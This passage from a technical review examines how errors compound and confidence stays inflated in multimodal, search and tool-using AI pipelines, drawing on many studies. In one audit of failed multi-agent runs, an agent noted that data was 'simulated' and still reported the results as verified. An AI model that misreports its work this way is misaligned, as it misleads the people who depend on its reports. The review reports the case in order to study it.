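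Even in that condition, dependence mattered much less than overconfidence. The product of the true step accuracies was 0.372, and the model got all four questions right in 42.0% of chains, so dependence made the product too low by 0.048. But multiplying the model's stated confidences gave 0.840 on average, twice the real success rate, because modest overconfidence at each step compounded over four steps. Across the four conditions, the model stated between 90% and 98% confidence in its answers and got 73% to 79% of them right.

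The other setting was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores through text commands in up to 50 steps. Each action changes the starting situation for the next. A built-in planner calculates how many actions are still needed, and Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not increase that number. Dependence between steps was much clearer here. In 512 episodes with the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the step accuracies gave a 49.0% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake, but the actual rate was 62.2%. For 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%.

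Some of this gap arises because chores differ in difficulty, not because one step affects another. Every step of an easy chore is easier, so successes cluster on easy chores and failures on hard ones. Similarly, a cluttered picture could cause errors in both a captioner and a text detector even though neither uses the other's output. Lin and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing repeated attempts at the same chore. The correlation between success at a step and having no earlier errors fell from 0.079 to 0.035, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The size of the effect depends heavily on how one scores the steps. With a stricter definition of a correct step, based on progress toward the goal, the correlation was 0.395. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a correlation of 0.265 under the stricter definition and no clear correlation under the lenient one.

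Sinha and colleagues tested more directly whether errors cause further errors, again with text only. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more wrong totals. The researchers scored each addition on its own, so a wrong starting total doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Larger models were just as susceptible.

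Versions of the Qwen3 models that write out reasoning before they answer did not have this weakness. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. A solution generator in a captioning pipeline can't ignore the caption in the same way, because the caption may be its only description of the picture. It would need to detect that the caption is false, which is a different skill from ignoring earlier mistakes.

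### When one bad step does not ruin the answer

The no-recovery assumption can cause a larger error than the independence assumption. The hypothetical numbers below extend the example at the start of this section. The captioner still works 85% of the time and the search 75%, but now the pipeline can sometimes give the right answer when one or both fail.

| Caption | Search result | Chance of a right answer | How often, if independent | How often, if the query comes from the caption |
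|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.95 | 0.6375 | 0.7225 |
| Bad | Good | 0.55 | 0.1125 | 0.0275 |
| Good | Bad | 0.80 | 0.2125 | 0.1275 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.30 | 0.0375 | 0.1225 |
| **Overall accuracy** | | | **0.849** | **0.840** |

If the caption and search fail independently, both are good on 64% of questions. Multiplying each row's frequency by its chance of a right answer and adding the results gives an accuracy of 0.849. The product rule gives 0.61 because it includes only the first row, which leaves out the 24 percentage points of right answers that the pipeline reaches despite bad evidence.

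The last column describes a pipeline that writes its search query from the caption. The search succeeds 85% of the time after a good caption and only 18% of the time after a bad one, so its overall rate is still 75%. Both pieces of evidence are good on 72% of questions, up from 64%, but accuracy falls slightly, to 0.840.

Accuracy falls because the two failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Each of the two rows with one failure loses 0.085 in probability, while the rows with no failures and two failures each gain 0.085. The chances of a right answer add up to 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25 for the rows that gain and 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35 for the rows that lose. The net change in accuracy is 0.085 × (1.25 − 1.35) = −0.0085, a drop of just under one percentage point.

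Dependence between failures can raise or lower accuracy, according to how well one source can substitute for the other. In this example, a bad search result lowers accuracy by 15 points when the caption is good and by 25 when it is bad, so accuracy is higher when the failures fall on different questions. If any single failure were enough to make the answer wrong, concentrating the failures on the same questions would raise accuracy from 0.61 to 0.69.

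If the solution generator assumed its evidence was correct, it would report 95% confidence every time, which is correct for the first row of the table. Over all questions, it would be overconfident by about 10 points if the failures were independent and 11 if the query came from the caption. The error is much larger when both pieces of evidence are bad, because the system still reports 95% but is right only 30% of the time. Writing the query from the caption raises the share of such questions from about 4% to 12%, and they then account for more than half of all wrong answers. A system that reported the product rule's 61% would instead be underconfident by more than 20 points.

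### How pipelines absorb errors

The chances of a right answer in the table are invented, but several mechanisms, including prior knowledge, can keep such chances well above zero. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 71.5% of ScienceQA's image questions correctly without the pictures, compared with the 40.1% expected from random guessing. A pipeline can therefore answer many of these questions correctly without a caption. A wrong caption may do more damage than a missing one, though, because it can make a particular wrong answer more likely.

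Prior knowledge helps much less when a question depends on its picture. In *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) tested four multimodal models on questions that require web searches about a picture. They took 208 cases in which a model had answered correctly, replaced the picture with a blank image and ran the model again. Only two of the answers were still right, and in both cases the question's wording contained enough information to answer it.

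A model can also make up for a failed tool if it has another route to the answer. Wu and colleagues removed reverse image search, a tool that finds web pages showing a given picture. Among runs that produced an answer, accuracy dropped by 14 to 19 points for three of the models but by only 4.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognized the picture before calling any tool. *MMSearch-Plus* (2025), which introduced the questions used in that experiment, also reports that agents can reach the right answer by searching, cropping the image and checking in various orders.

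Retries let a pipeline undo an error before it reaches the answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a simple probability model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no chance of recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, which matches the product rule. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of runs are clean after 100 steps.

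*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a suitable text-only task by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and handling errors at each one. For example, the system treats a badly formatted reply as a sign that the reasoning may also be wrong. Without such corrections, an even chance of completing a million steps would require an error rate below one per million. Captions are harder to check than small, well-defined steps, and Chameleon can't request a second caption because its plan is fixed.

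Agents may also recover too late to finish the task. On ALFWorld, agents recovered from their first error in about 60% of episodes, meaning that they reached a point where no more work remained than before the error. But they completed the chore in only 10% of those episodes with Qwen and 8% with Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to agents using so many steps to undo the damage that they had too few left to finish within the limit.

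Finally, a random guess on a multiple-choice question is sometimes right. If the example pipeline guessed at random whenever either piece of evidence was bad, its accuracy would be 79% on two-option questions and 68% on five-option ones, compared with the product rule's 61%. But bad evidence can also lead a pipeline to reason its way to a wrong option, as the kite caption did with Chameleon. If this happens often enough, accuracy can fall below chance. The table's 0.30 for two bad pieces of evidence would be well below the 0.50 expected from guessing on a two-option question.

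Absorbed errors are hard to notice because the final answer is right. In the independent version of the example, 29% of right answers follow at least one piece of bad evidence. Wu and colleagues looked for such cases by having a language model judge each run for faults, such as citing a page that does not support the claim. Of the runs in which Gemini 3.1 Pro produced an answer, 61.3% had the right answer, but only 54.0% had the right answer and no faults. For the other models, the difference was 3 points or less. These figures are rough, because different judges often disagreed about which faults a run contained.

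### How pipelines amplify errors

An error can grow when a later step uses it to search for more evidence. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) describes an agent that received a generic picture about songwriting and had to identify the person in question. The agent guessed Taylor Swift and found web pages about her induction into the Songwriters Hall of Fame, but the correct answer was Ben Peters. The pages' agreement with one another did not support the guess as it normally would, because the guess had determined what the agent searched for.

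A bad image description can also override correct information elsewhere in the pipeline. *V-Mem* (2026) presents a memory system for agents that discuss pictures with users. Its final step is text-only and uses both the conversation and a written description of the picture. The researchers examined 21 wrong answers to questions that came with a picture. In all 21, the conversation contained the right answer, but the model followed the description. For example, it answered "Blue Mosque" when the conversation had identified the building as Hagia Sophia. Removing the descriptions would not have helped overall, because they also supplied many of the right answers. The audit covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often the conversation corrected a bad description.

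Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. They had the language model Claude read each run in full and trace the error that led to the failure. In 68 of the runs, or 72%, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, an agent checking the results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

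Trying again is not always enough to fix an error. When the agents in these runs changed their plans, they typically chose a different next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, and the same problem came back in another form. All of these runs had failed, so we can't tell from them how often agents catch an error in time.

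## Why does confidence stay high when the evidence is wrong?

A model that takes captions and search results at face value will be as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. A tool can also raise the model's confidence in answers that stay wrong, though this may depend on the kind of tool.

### A small model with and without tools

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared search, an evidence tool, with a code interpreter, a verification tool. They tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on text-only questions and had it state its confidence as a number. The model answered each question in three settings: from memory alone, with a prompt that let it call the tool, and after it had learned to use the tool through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

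The search questions came from NQ, a set of questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. The interpreter questions came from AIME and MATH-500, two sources of competition math problems. The trained version searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web.

For each dataset, Xuan and colleagues took the questions that the model got wrong in all three settings and averaged its confidence in each setting. Every answer in this average is wrong, so a tool can't raise the average by helping the model answer more questions correctly. The table gives the average, with accuracy on the whole dataset in brackets.

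| Dataset and tool | From memory | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

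Compared with answering from memory, using search after training made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and using the interpreter made it less confident. Both differences were statistically significant.

Search also improved accuracy, which gave better grounds for confidence in the model's answers as a whole. But the model's stated confidence in the NQ answers that stayed wrong was already 88% before search, about twice the accuracy it later reached with search, so there was no good reason for that confidence to rise further.

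Xuan and colleagues' measure does not support their claim that the result shows a marked deterioration in calibration. On NQ, accuracy rose by about 28 points and confidence in the persistent errors by only 7, so the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy probably narrowed. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by about 9 points and confidence in the persistent errors by about 11, so the gap may have widened slightly.

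Some of the increase may come from training rather than search itself. On NQ, prompting the model to search added 0.022 to its confidence in wrong answers, and training added another 0.047. That training rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, but not accurate confidence. Training can't be the whole explanation, because the interpreter-trained model became less confident in its errors.

The comparison between the two tools is weaker than the comparison within each one. Search was tested only on factual questions and the interpreter only on mathematics, so the subject could account for some of the difference. Confidence in wrong mathematics answers also started at about 97%, which left almost no room for an increase. Even with the interpreter, the model's stated confidence in wrong answers was 87% to 89%.

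Another of their experiments shows more directly how little the model's confidence depended on the quality of its evidence. They asked the search-trained model 1,000 short factual questions, once with the Wikipedia copy and once with a commercial live web search service. Accuracy was 34.8% with the copy and 76.2% with the live web, and ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 96% with the copy and 97% with the live web.

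### Why searching might raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the tools mainly to feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search engine usually returns passages whether or not they are relevant, so a failed search can look like a successful one. The researchers also suggest that the model may mistake words shared by the passages and the question for support, and that it may treat having searched as having checked its answer. They argue for these explanations but don't test them.

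In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested part of this on two open, text-only models with 8 billion parameters. They gave the models a passage that contained the correct answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Average stated confidence rose when the extra passages were included, whether they were on a related subject or had nothing to do with the question.

Extra text can raise confidence without adding support. Even unrelated passages had this effect, so word overlap can't be the only cause. These passages also made confidence less informative, with AUROC falling by 8.6% for one model and 15.7% for the other. For example, a passage about disposable gloves might make a pipeline more confident in its answer about jump ropes without changing the answer.

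Liu and colleagues also added passages that supported a wrong answer. This contradictory evidence should have made the models less confident, but their confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. Since confidence barely changed, most of that increase must come from less accurate answers.

The idea that models treat searching as checking is harder to test. The closest evidence comes from *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which measured how often models say that they lack the information to answer. Its 300 text-only questions cover features added to the video game Minecraft after the date of the documents that the models could search. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The documents cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so a model should say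 that it lacks the information. Gemma 4 31B did so, but Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points, when it actually provides 4.

They tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without reasoning. In 38 configurations, a single search made models significantly more likely to admit ignorance than no search did. This is evidence against a simple rule that search makes models overconfident. But when models could request up to two more rounds of search, they became less likely to admit ignorance in 30 of the 40 configurations. Accuracy on a separate set of answerable questions hardly changed, from 68.5% with one search to 69.3% with more.

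That pattern is consistent with models treating repeated searches as verification, but the amount of text could also explain it. Models were also less likely to answer that they didn't know when a single search returned ten passages instead of five. A cleaner test would give a model the same passages twice, once as the result of its own search and once as part of the question.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agents had more information by then, but the differences were not always significant. Agents were best calibrated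 when the prompt told them to look for bugs in the work instead of just assessing it.

Models can sometimes answer correctly with too little evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that when the retrieved text was insufficient, the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often gave wrong answers instead of declining. But leading models were also right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. A model that always declined would lose those correct answers, so it should lower its confidence instead.

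### Doubt that disappears between modules

Confidence can also stay high because one module's uncertainty never reaches the module that reports confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one module makes a choice under uncertainty, such as which query to send, and passes on only the choice. The next module receives a well-formed query, caption or answer and treats it as more reliable than it is, which Shi and colleagues call confidence laundering.

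They illustrate the loss with a module that chooses among three search queries. In one case, it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another, 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The entropy is 0.23 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. Yet the module sends the same query both times, because the same option is ahead. Written with π for the probabilities and Φ for the rule that picks one query,

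```
π₁ ≠ π₂,   but   Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) = query 1
```

If a later module estimates uncertainty from the query alone, its estimate must be the same whether that query was clearly the most likely or only slightly more likely than two others. The module may still detect that the search results look weak, but it has no record of the other two queries and so no basis for trying them.

An ambiguity can disappear in the same way when a module summarizes search results. In one of Shi and colleagues' invented examples, the question is where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. A module condenses the results to two statements, that Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack and that he was born in Germany. The solution writer's input then makes the ambiguous question look simple, with a clear answer.

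To measure the loss, Shi and colleagues turned HotpotQA into a text-only web-search task. A small model, which they call Qwen-1.5B, received each question without its usual reference passages. It wrote a query, read the titles and snippets that the search service Tavily returned, and answered. They repeated this 20 times per question and used semantic entropy to label the model as certain or uncertain on each question.

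The model was very unstable, giving about eight different answers to a typical question. Its uncertainty was high on 78% of the questions labeled easy in HotpotQA, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones, so a later module could not infer the model's uncertainty from a question's difficulty label.

The main test checked whether a separate predictor could use what the model passed on to tell questions labeled certain from those labeled uncertain. AUROC here is the chance that the predictor ranks an uncertain question above a certain one, regardless of whether the answers were correct.

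| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

It was therefore hard to tell from an answer alone how unstable it was. A single number helped only slightly, and a written description helped more. The accuracy figures may overstate how well the predictors did. Across the three difficulty levels, 79% of questions had high uncertainty, so if the test questions had the same mix, a predictor that always chose "uncertain" would do about as well as the one given the written description. This imbalance does not inflate AUROC.

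Shi and colleagues propose that a model pass on its internal state, the numbers it computes as it writes, along with its output. They call this latent uncertainty. The next module could receive it as a risk score, a few extra input vectors or a direct copy of part of the state. They argue that a richer signal could show how doubtful a choice was and why, helping the next module decide whether to search again, request clarification or look for other evidence. They also report that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every downstream model they tested. But the AUROC results show only that a predictor can recover the uncertainty, not that a pipeline gives better answers or better final confidence estimates when it has this information.

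The proposal would be hard to apply to a search-and-caption pipeline. Commercial models and search engines usually don't expose their internal states, and a different language model couldn't use a captioner's internal state without extra training to connect the two. A module can also pass on only the uncertainty present in its outputs or internal state. If a captioner always described a jump rope as scissors, its samples would agree and its internal state might show no uncertainty.

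### How reasoning can inflate confidence

The solution generator can also add unjustified confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared confidence estimates from open vision-language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

The main score, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, and differences in accuracy affect it little. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images. The self-check compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether its answer is correct.

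| Reasoning | Accuracy | Rejection ratio: answer probability | Rejection ratio: self-check | Rejection ratio: self-consistency, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.473 | 0.345 |
| Prompted | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.557 | 0.684 |
| Version trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.291 | 0.767 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but made the probability of its answer less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the version trained to reason, that probability was almost useless for this purpose. Self-consistency became much more informative, while results for the self-check were mixed. But on OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge, prompted reasoning lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 52.1% and the rejection ratio for answer probability from 0.525 to 0.241.

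Welch and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the text the model has already written before it answers. In one of their examples, the model measures an object as 3 inches long when the correct answer is 2. As its reasoning moves toward 3, the probability of "3" as the final answer rises because it is the obvious way to finish the text. A high probability therefore means that the answer agrees with the reasoning, which may be wrong. The same would apply to Chameleon's solution generator if the probability of its final answer letter were used as a confidence estimate.

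Researchers tested whether a model becomes overconfident when its reasoning states the answer, using about 3,900 OK-VQA questions where it did so. They replaced every mention of the answer with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking an equal number of random words raised it only to 0.210. Confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer, so length does not explain the overconfidence.

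Self-consistency was not reliable on every task. When models had to name the breed in pet photographs, prompting them to reason lowered self-consistency's rejection ratio from 0.525 to 0.264. The models in these experiments could also look at the image again for every sample, which a text-only solution generator with a fixed caption can't do.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that text-only reasoning models adjusted the confidence they stated in words as they reasoned, and became better calibrated. Considering alternatives and going back on earlier steps contributed most. This is compatible with the findings of Welch and colleagues, who saw the clearest damage in answer probabilities. A model that has reasoned its way to an answer will give that answer a high probability, but it can still report the doubts it raised along the way.

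### Evidence from larger models

Larger models are often better calibrated, so results from a model with 3 billion parameters may not apply to them. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that the larger model in each generation had a lower Brier score than the smaller one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. In the GPT-5 family, the score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort and about 0.12 with standard or high effort. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the advantage may come from better answers.

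Thakur and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions correctly, but they found no significant association between a model's size or release date and how often it admitted ignorance.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 text-only questions about invented financial documents, with three runs per question. The models used search and programming tools to explore a folder that held either only the relevant documents or those documents among many others. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points with the larger folder, and it fell for all six models.

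GPT-5.6-sol's confidence barely changed when the evidence was harder to find. With only the relevant documents, it gave every answer at least 90% confidence, averaging about 98%, and was right 83% of the time. With the larger folder, it still put 118 of 123 answers in that range, with the same average confidence and 81% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. In the same range, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy with only the relevant documents and was about 5 points too high with the larger folder, where it also gave fewer answers such high confidence.

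Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers in the larger folder came with at least 80% confidence. This figure is uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong when they used a different format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". With provisional corrections, the share fell to about 50%.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a text-only web-browsing test, also produced mixed results. Models had up to ten searches for each of 300 difficult questions about Korea. GPT-5.5 answered 46% correctly, with a calibration error of 32 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 30% correctly, but its calibration error was lower, at 18 points. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did worse than both on each measure, with 11% accuracy and a calibration error of 57 points.

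Unlike those two tests, *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compares the same models with and without search. It covers ten large models, and most of its results are the opposite of those from the small-model pilot. The models estimated the probability of events in 150 prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as elections and sports results. Each model made forecasts at five points in a market's life, both with and without web search. Search improved the overall Brier-based score of all ten models.

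However, search made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, and it lowered the scores of seven of the ten models on political markets. Without search, GPT-5.2's political forecasts were about as good as the market's, but with search their mean squared error was 48% higher than the market's. We can't tell from these scores whether search made GPT-5.2 too confident or led it toward the wrong outcomes.

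## Can a tool's uncertainty be added to the model's?

A single caption doesn't show the solution generator whether the captioner rated another caption almost as likely. If the captioner also reported its uncertainty, a pipeline could combine it with the language model's. *Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025) shows how to do this with entropy for a system that calls one tool and then answers.

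In their framework, the language model reads a question x and writes a tool call a. The tool returns an output z, and the language model uses x and z to write the answer y. The probability of a whole run is the product of three probabilities:

```
p(y, z, a | x) = p(y | z, x) · p(z | a) · p(a | x)
```

Adding a tool's uncertainty to the model's assumes that the tool call affects the answer only through the tool's output. It also requires the tool's entropy, so the tool has to give a probability for each output it might return.

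The entropy of the answer then has five terms:

```
H(y | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x) − H(a | y, x) − H(z | y, a, x)
```

- `H(a | x)` is the uncertainty about which call the model will write.
- `H(z | a)` is the uncertainty about what the tool will return for a given call.
- `H(y | z, x)` is the uncertainty about the answer once the tool's output is known.
- `H(a | y, x)` is the uncertainty about the call that remains once the answer is known.
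- `H(z | y, a, x)` is the uncertainty about the tool's output that remains once the call and the answer are known.

The three added terms give the uncertainty of the whole run, which is more than the uncertainty of the answer because two runs can make different tool calls and receive different outputs but still reach the same answer. The subtracted terms remove the variation that doesn't change the answer.

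The subtracted terms are hard to estimate because they require working backwards from the answer. Using Bayes' rule to find how likely each call was, given the answer, requires a sum over every call the model could have written, and a call can be almost any string of text. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy say the tool's output poses a similar problem. That is true of captions and search results, but a classifier with three possible outputs is much easier, because for a given call one only needs to compare how likely the answer is under each output.

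### The strong tool approximation

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy avoid the subtracted terms by assuming what they call a strong tool. The name describes the task and not the quality of the tool. The question must be very hard without the tool's output and almost obvious with it, and the answer must make it easy to infer what the tool returned. The question must also contain everything needed to write the call, so that knowing the answer reveals little more about the call. In a shorter conference version, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy write these conditions as

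```
H(z | y, a) ≈ 0     and     H(a | x) − H(a | x, y) ≈ 0
```

Three of the five terms then disappear, which leaves

```
uncertainty ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)
```

The semantic version replaces the entropy over the answer's wordings with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning.

Suppose a picture shows a jump rope, and the question is whether the object is hard or bendable. The captioner gives a probability of 0.7 to "jump rope", 0.2 to "scissors" and 0.1 to "cable", which has an entropy of 0.80 in natural logarithms. For each caption, the language model's sampled answers split nine to one, which has an entropy of 0.33. The two entropies add up to 1.13. If the captioner instead gave probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its entropy would be 0.11 and the sum 0.44, so the pipeline would treat the answer as more reliable.

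The sum can rank answers, but it isn't the entropy of the answer here, because it exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a choice between two options. Suppose the model answers "bendable" in nine samples out of ten after "jump rope" or "cable", and "hard" in nine out of ten after "scissors". The overall probability of "bendable" is then 0.74, and the true entropy of the answer is 0.57. Most of the excess comes from uncertainty about whether the caption was "jump rope" or "cable", which usually lead to the same answer. With the more certain captioner, the sum is closer to the true entropy, at 0.44 against 0.34.

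Dropping the leftover uncertainty about the tool's output makes the sum too high, as in this example, while dropping the uncertainty about the call makes it too low if different calls lead to different answers. A captioner's call is just the picture, so it adds no uncertainty. But a model that is almost equally likely to write any of three search queries may reach three different answers, and the sum would leave out that uncertainty.

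Adding the call's entropy back would not catch every bad call, because a model can be certain about the wrong one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) describes itself as the first comprehensive evaluation of uncertainty methods for tool calls, and tests how well they separate correct calls from incorrect ones. *T-Lens* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores miss many calls to tools that don't fit the request.

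Rerunning the whole pipeline many times and counting the answers would estimate the answer's entropy directly, without the five terms. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy don't compare their approximation with this method, which takes more compute.

### Results with a simulated classifier

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the approximation on text-only questions based on two well-known datasets, one of measurements of three kinds of iris flower and one of medical records for predicting diabetes. They generated 150 new data points for each dataset and had GPT-4o write a question about each point. One iris question gives a flower's measurements and asks which of two collectors, who want different species, will take it. They replaced the species names with labels such as "flower_type_1" so that the models would rely on the tool.

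The tool was a lookup table that simulated a classifier. It picked a class at random, with equal probabilities, for half of the samples and gave a high probability to the correct class for the other half. The researchers trained small neural networks on 30 questions from each dataset to estimate the subtracted terms, and evaluated every method on the other 120.

A third test on retrieval used 150 yes-or-no questions from the text-only dataset BoolQ. The document collection contained the right Wikipedia passage for only half of the questions. For each question, the system took the five most similar passages, turned their similarity scores into probabilities and drew one passage at random using those probabilities.

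The table gives each uncertainty score's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The sum is the semantic version of the approximation.

| Task and model | Sum | Semantic entropy of the final answer alone | Tool entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, Llama-3-8B | 0.845 | 0.615 | 0.806 |
| Iris, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.752 | 0.642 | 0.692 |
| Iris, Mistral-7B | 0.786 | 0.667 | 0.753 |
| Diabetes, Llama-3-8B | 0.791 | 0.663 | 0.642 |
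| Diabetes, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675 | 0.515 | 0.664 |
| Diabetes, Mistral-7B | 0.782 | 0.516 | 0.781 |
| BoolQ, Llama-3-8B | 0.648 | 0.570 | 0.629 |
| BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.675 | 0.662 | 0.635 |
| BoolQ, Mistral-7B | 0.668 | 0.502 | 0.667 |

The sum scored highest in every row, and on the iris and diabetes questions it was far better than the final answer's entropy alone. This supports the main idea that looking only at the answer misses the tool's uncertainty. The case for adding the two entropies is weaker, because in five of the nine rows the sum's AUROC was less than 0.02 above that of the better of its two parts. With 120 questions, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 is roughly 0.04, so differences that small could easily be chance.

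The approximation also did better than the five-term formula with estimated posteriors. For Llama-3-8B on the iris questions, the sum scored 0.845, compared with 0.766 for the full semantic formula. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy attribute this to poor estimates of the subtracted terms, since the networks had few examples to learn from.

The simulated classifier almost guaranteed that tool entropy would be informative. If it was always right when confident and the language model always followed it, two-thirds of all answers would be right, because a random pick among three classes is right one time in three. Three-quarters of those right answers would come from the confident half, and every wrong answer would come from the random half. Tool entropy alone would then have an AUROC of 0.875. The experiment shows that adding a tool's uncertainty to the model's works when the tool's uncertainty reliably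 predicts its mistakes, but it can't show whether this holds for real tools.

On BoolQ, the gains were smaller and less consistent. For Mistral-7B, the entropy over the answer's exact wordings scored 0.711 by itself, higher than either version of the sum. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy suggest that the models already knew some of the answers, and that using a passage takes more reasoning than using a classifier's output.

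The approximation also works badly for yes-or-no answers, because "yes" rarely reveals which passage the model read. If all five passages are equally likely, the retrieval entropy is 1.61. Knowing the answer can reduce this by at most 0.69, leaving at least 0.92, which the approximation treats as zero. The same problem affects the many ScienceQA questions with two options.

These results all concern ranking. To report a confidence, a pipeline would still have to convert the sum into a probability, using questions with known answers.

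### When a tool is certain and wrong

A tool's entropy doesn't show whether its top output is correct. If the captioner gives "scissors" a probability of 0.98 for a picture of a jump rope, its entropy is still 0.11. With the same nine-to-one split in the answers, the sum is again 0.44. The pipeline will usually give the wrong answer, "hard", and the method will rank it as more reliable than an answer from a pipeline whose captioner gave "jump rope" a probability of 0.7.

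*VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,000 answers from vision-language models. Among wrong answers with relatively high confidence (above 0.40), the main cause was that the model had invented or misperceived something in the image.

Low entropy is also an unreliable sign of correctness after a tool call. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured the entropy of agents' next-token probabilities on difficult mathematics and science questions and found that it often fell after a tool returned its output, whether the final answer was right or wrong. *Empirical Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Science* (Wagle, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) found that a retrieval model had lower entropy on its wrong answers than on its right ones in text-only science tasks. That model had only 220 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current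 systems.

A pipeline with both a captioner and a search engine is even harder to describe with a two-term sum. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy say their framework can treat several tools as one larger tool, but they expect the approximation to weaken because the model also has to choose among the tools. They expect it to weaken over several rounds of calls too, as early errors accumulate. Both conditions apply when a pipeline writes a search query from a caption.

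### Getting an uncertainty score from search

A web search engine normally returns a ranked list without a probability for each result it might have returned. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no simple way to estimate the uncertainty of what tools and users return. One possible substitute is the probability that the agent's own language model assigns to the text it receives.

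They tested this substitute on a text-only customer-service benchmark in which a second language model played the customer. The agent's probabilities for the customer's messages differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them. The test didn't include search results, but web pages also come from sources that the agent's model doesn't represent. Oh and colleagues see some promise in using a separate model to predict what the outside source will return.

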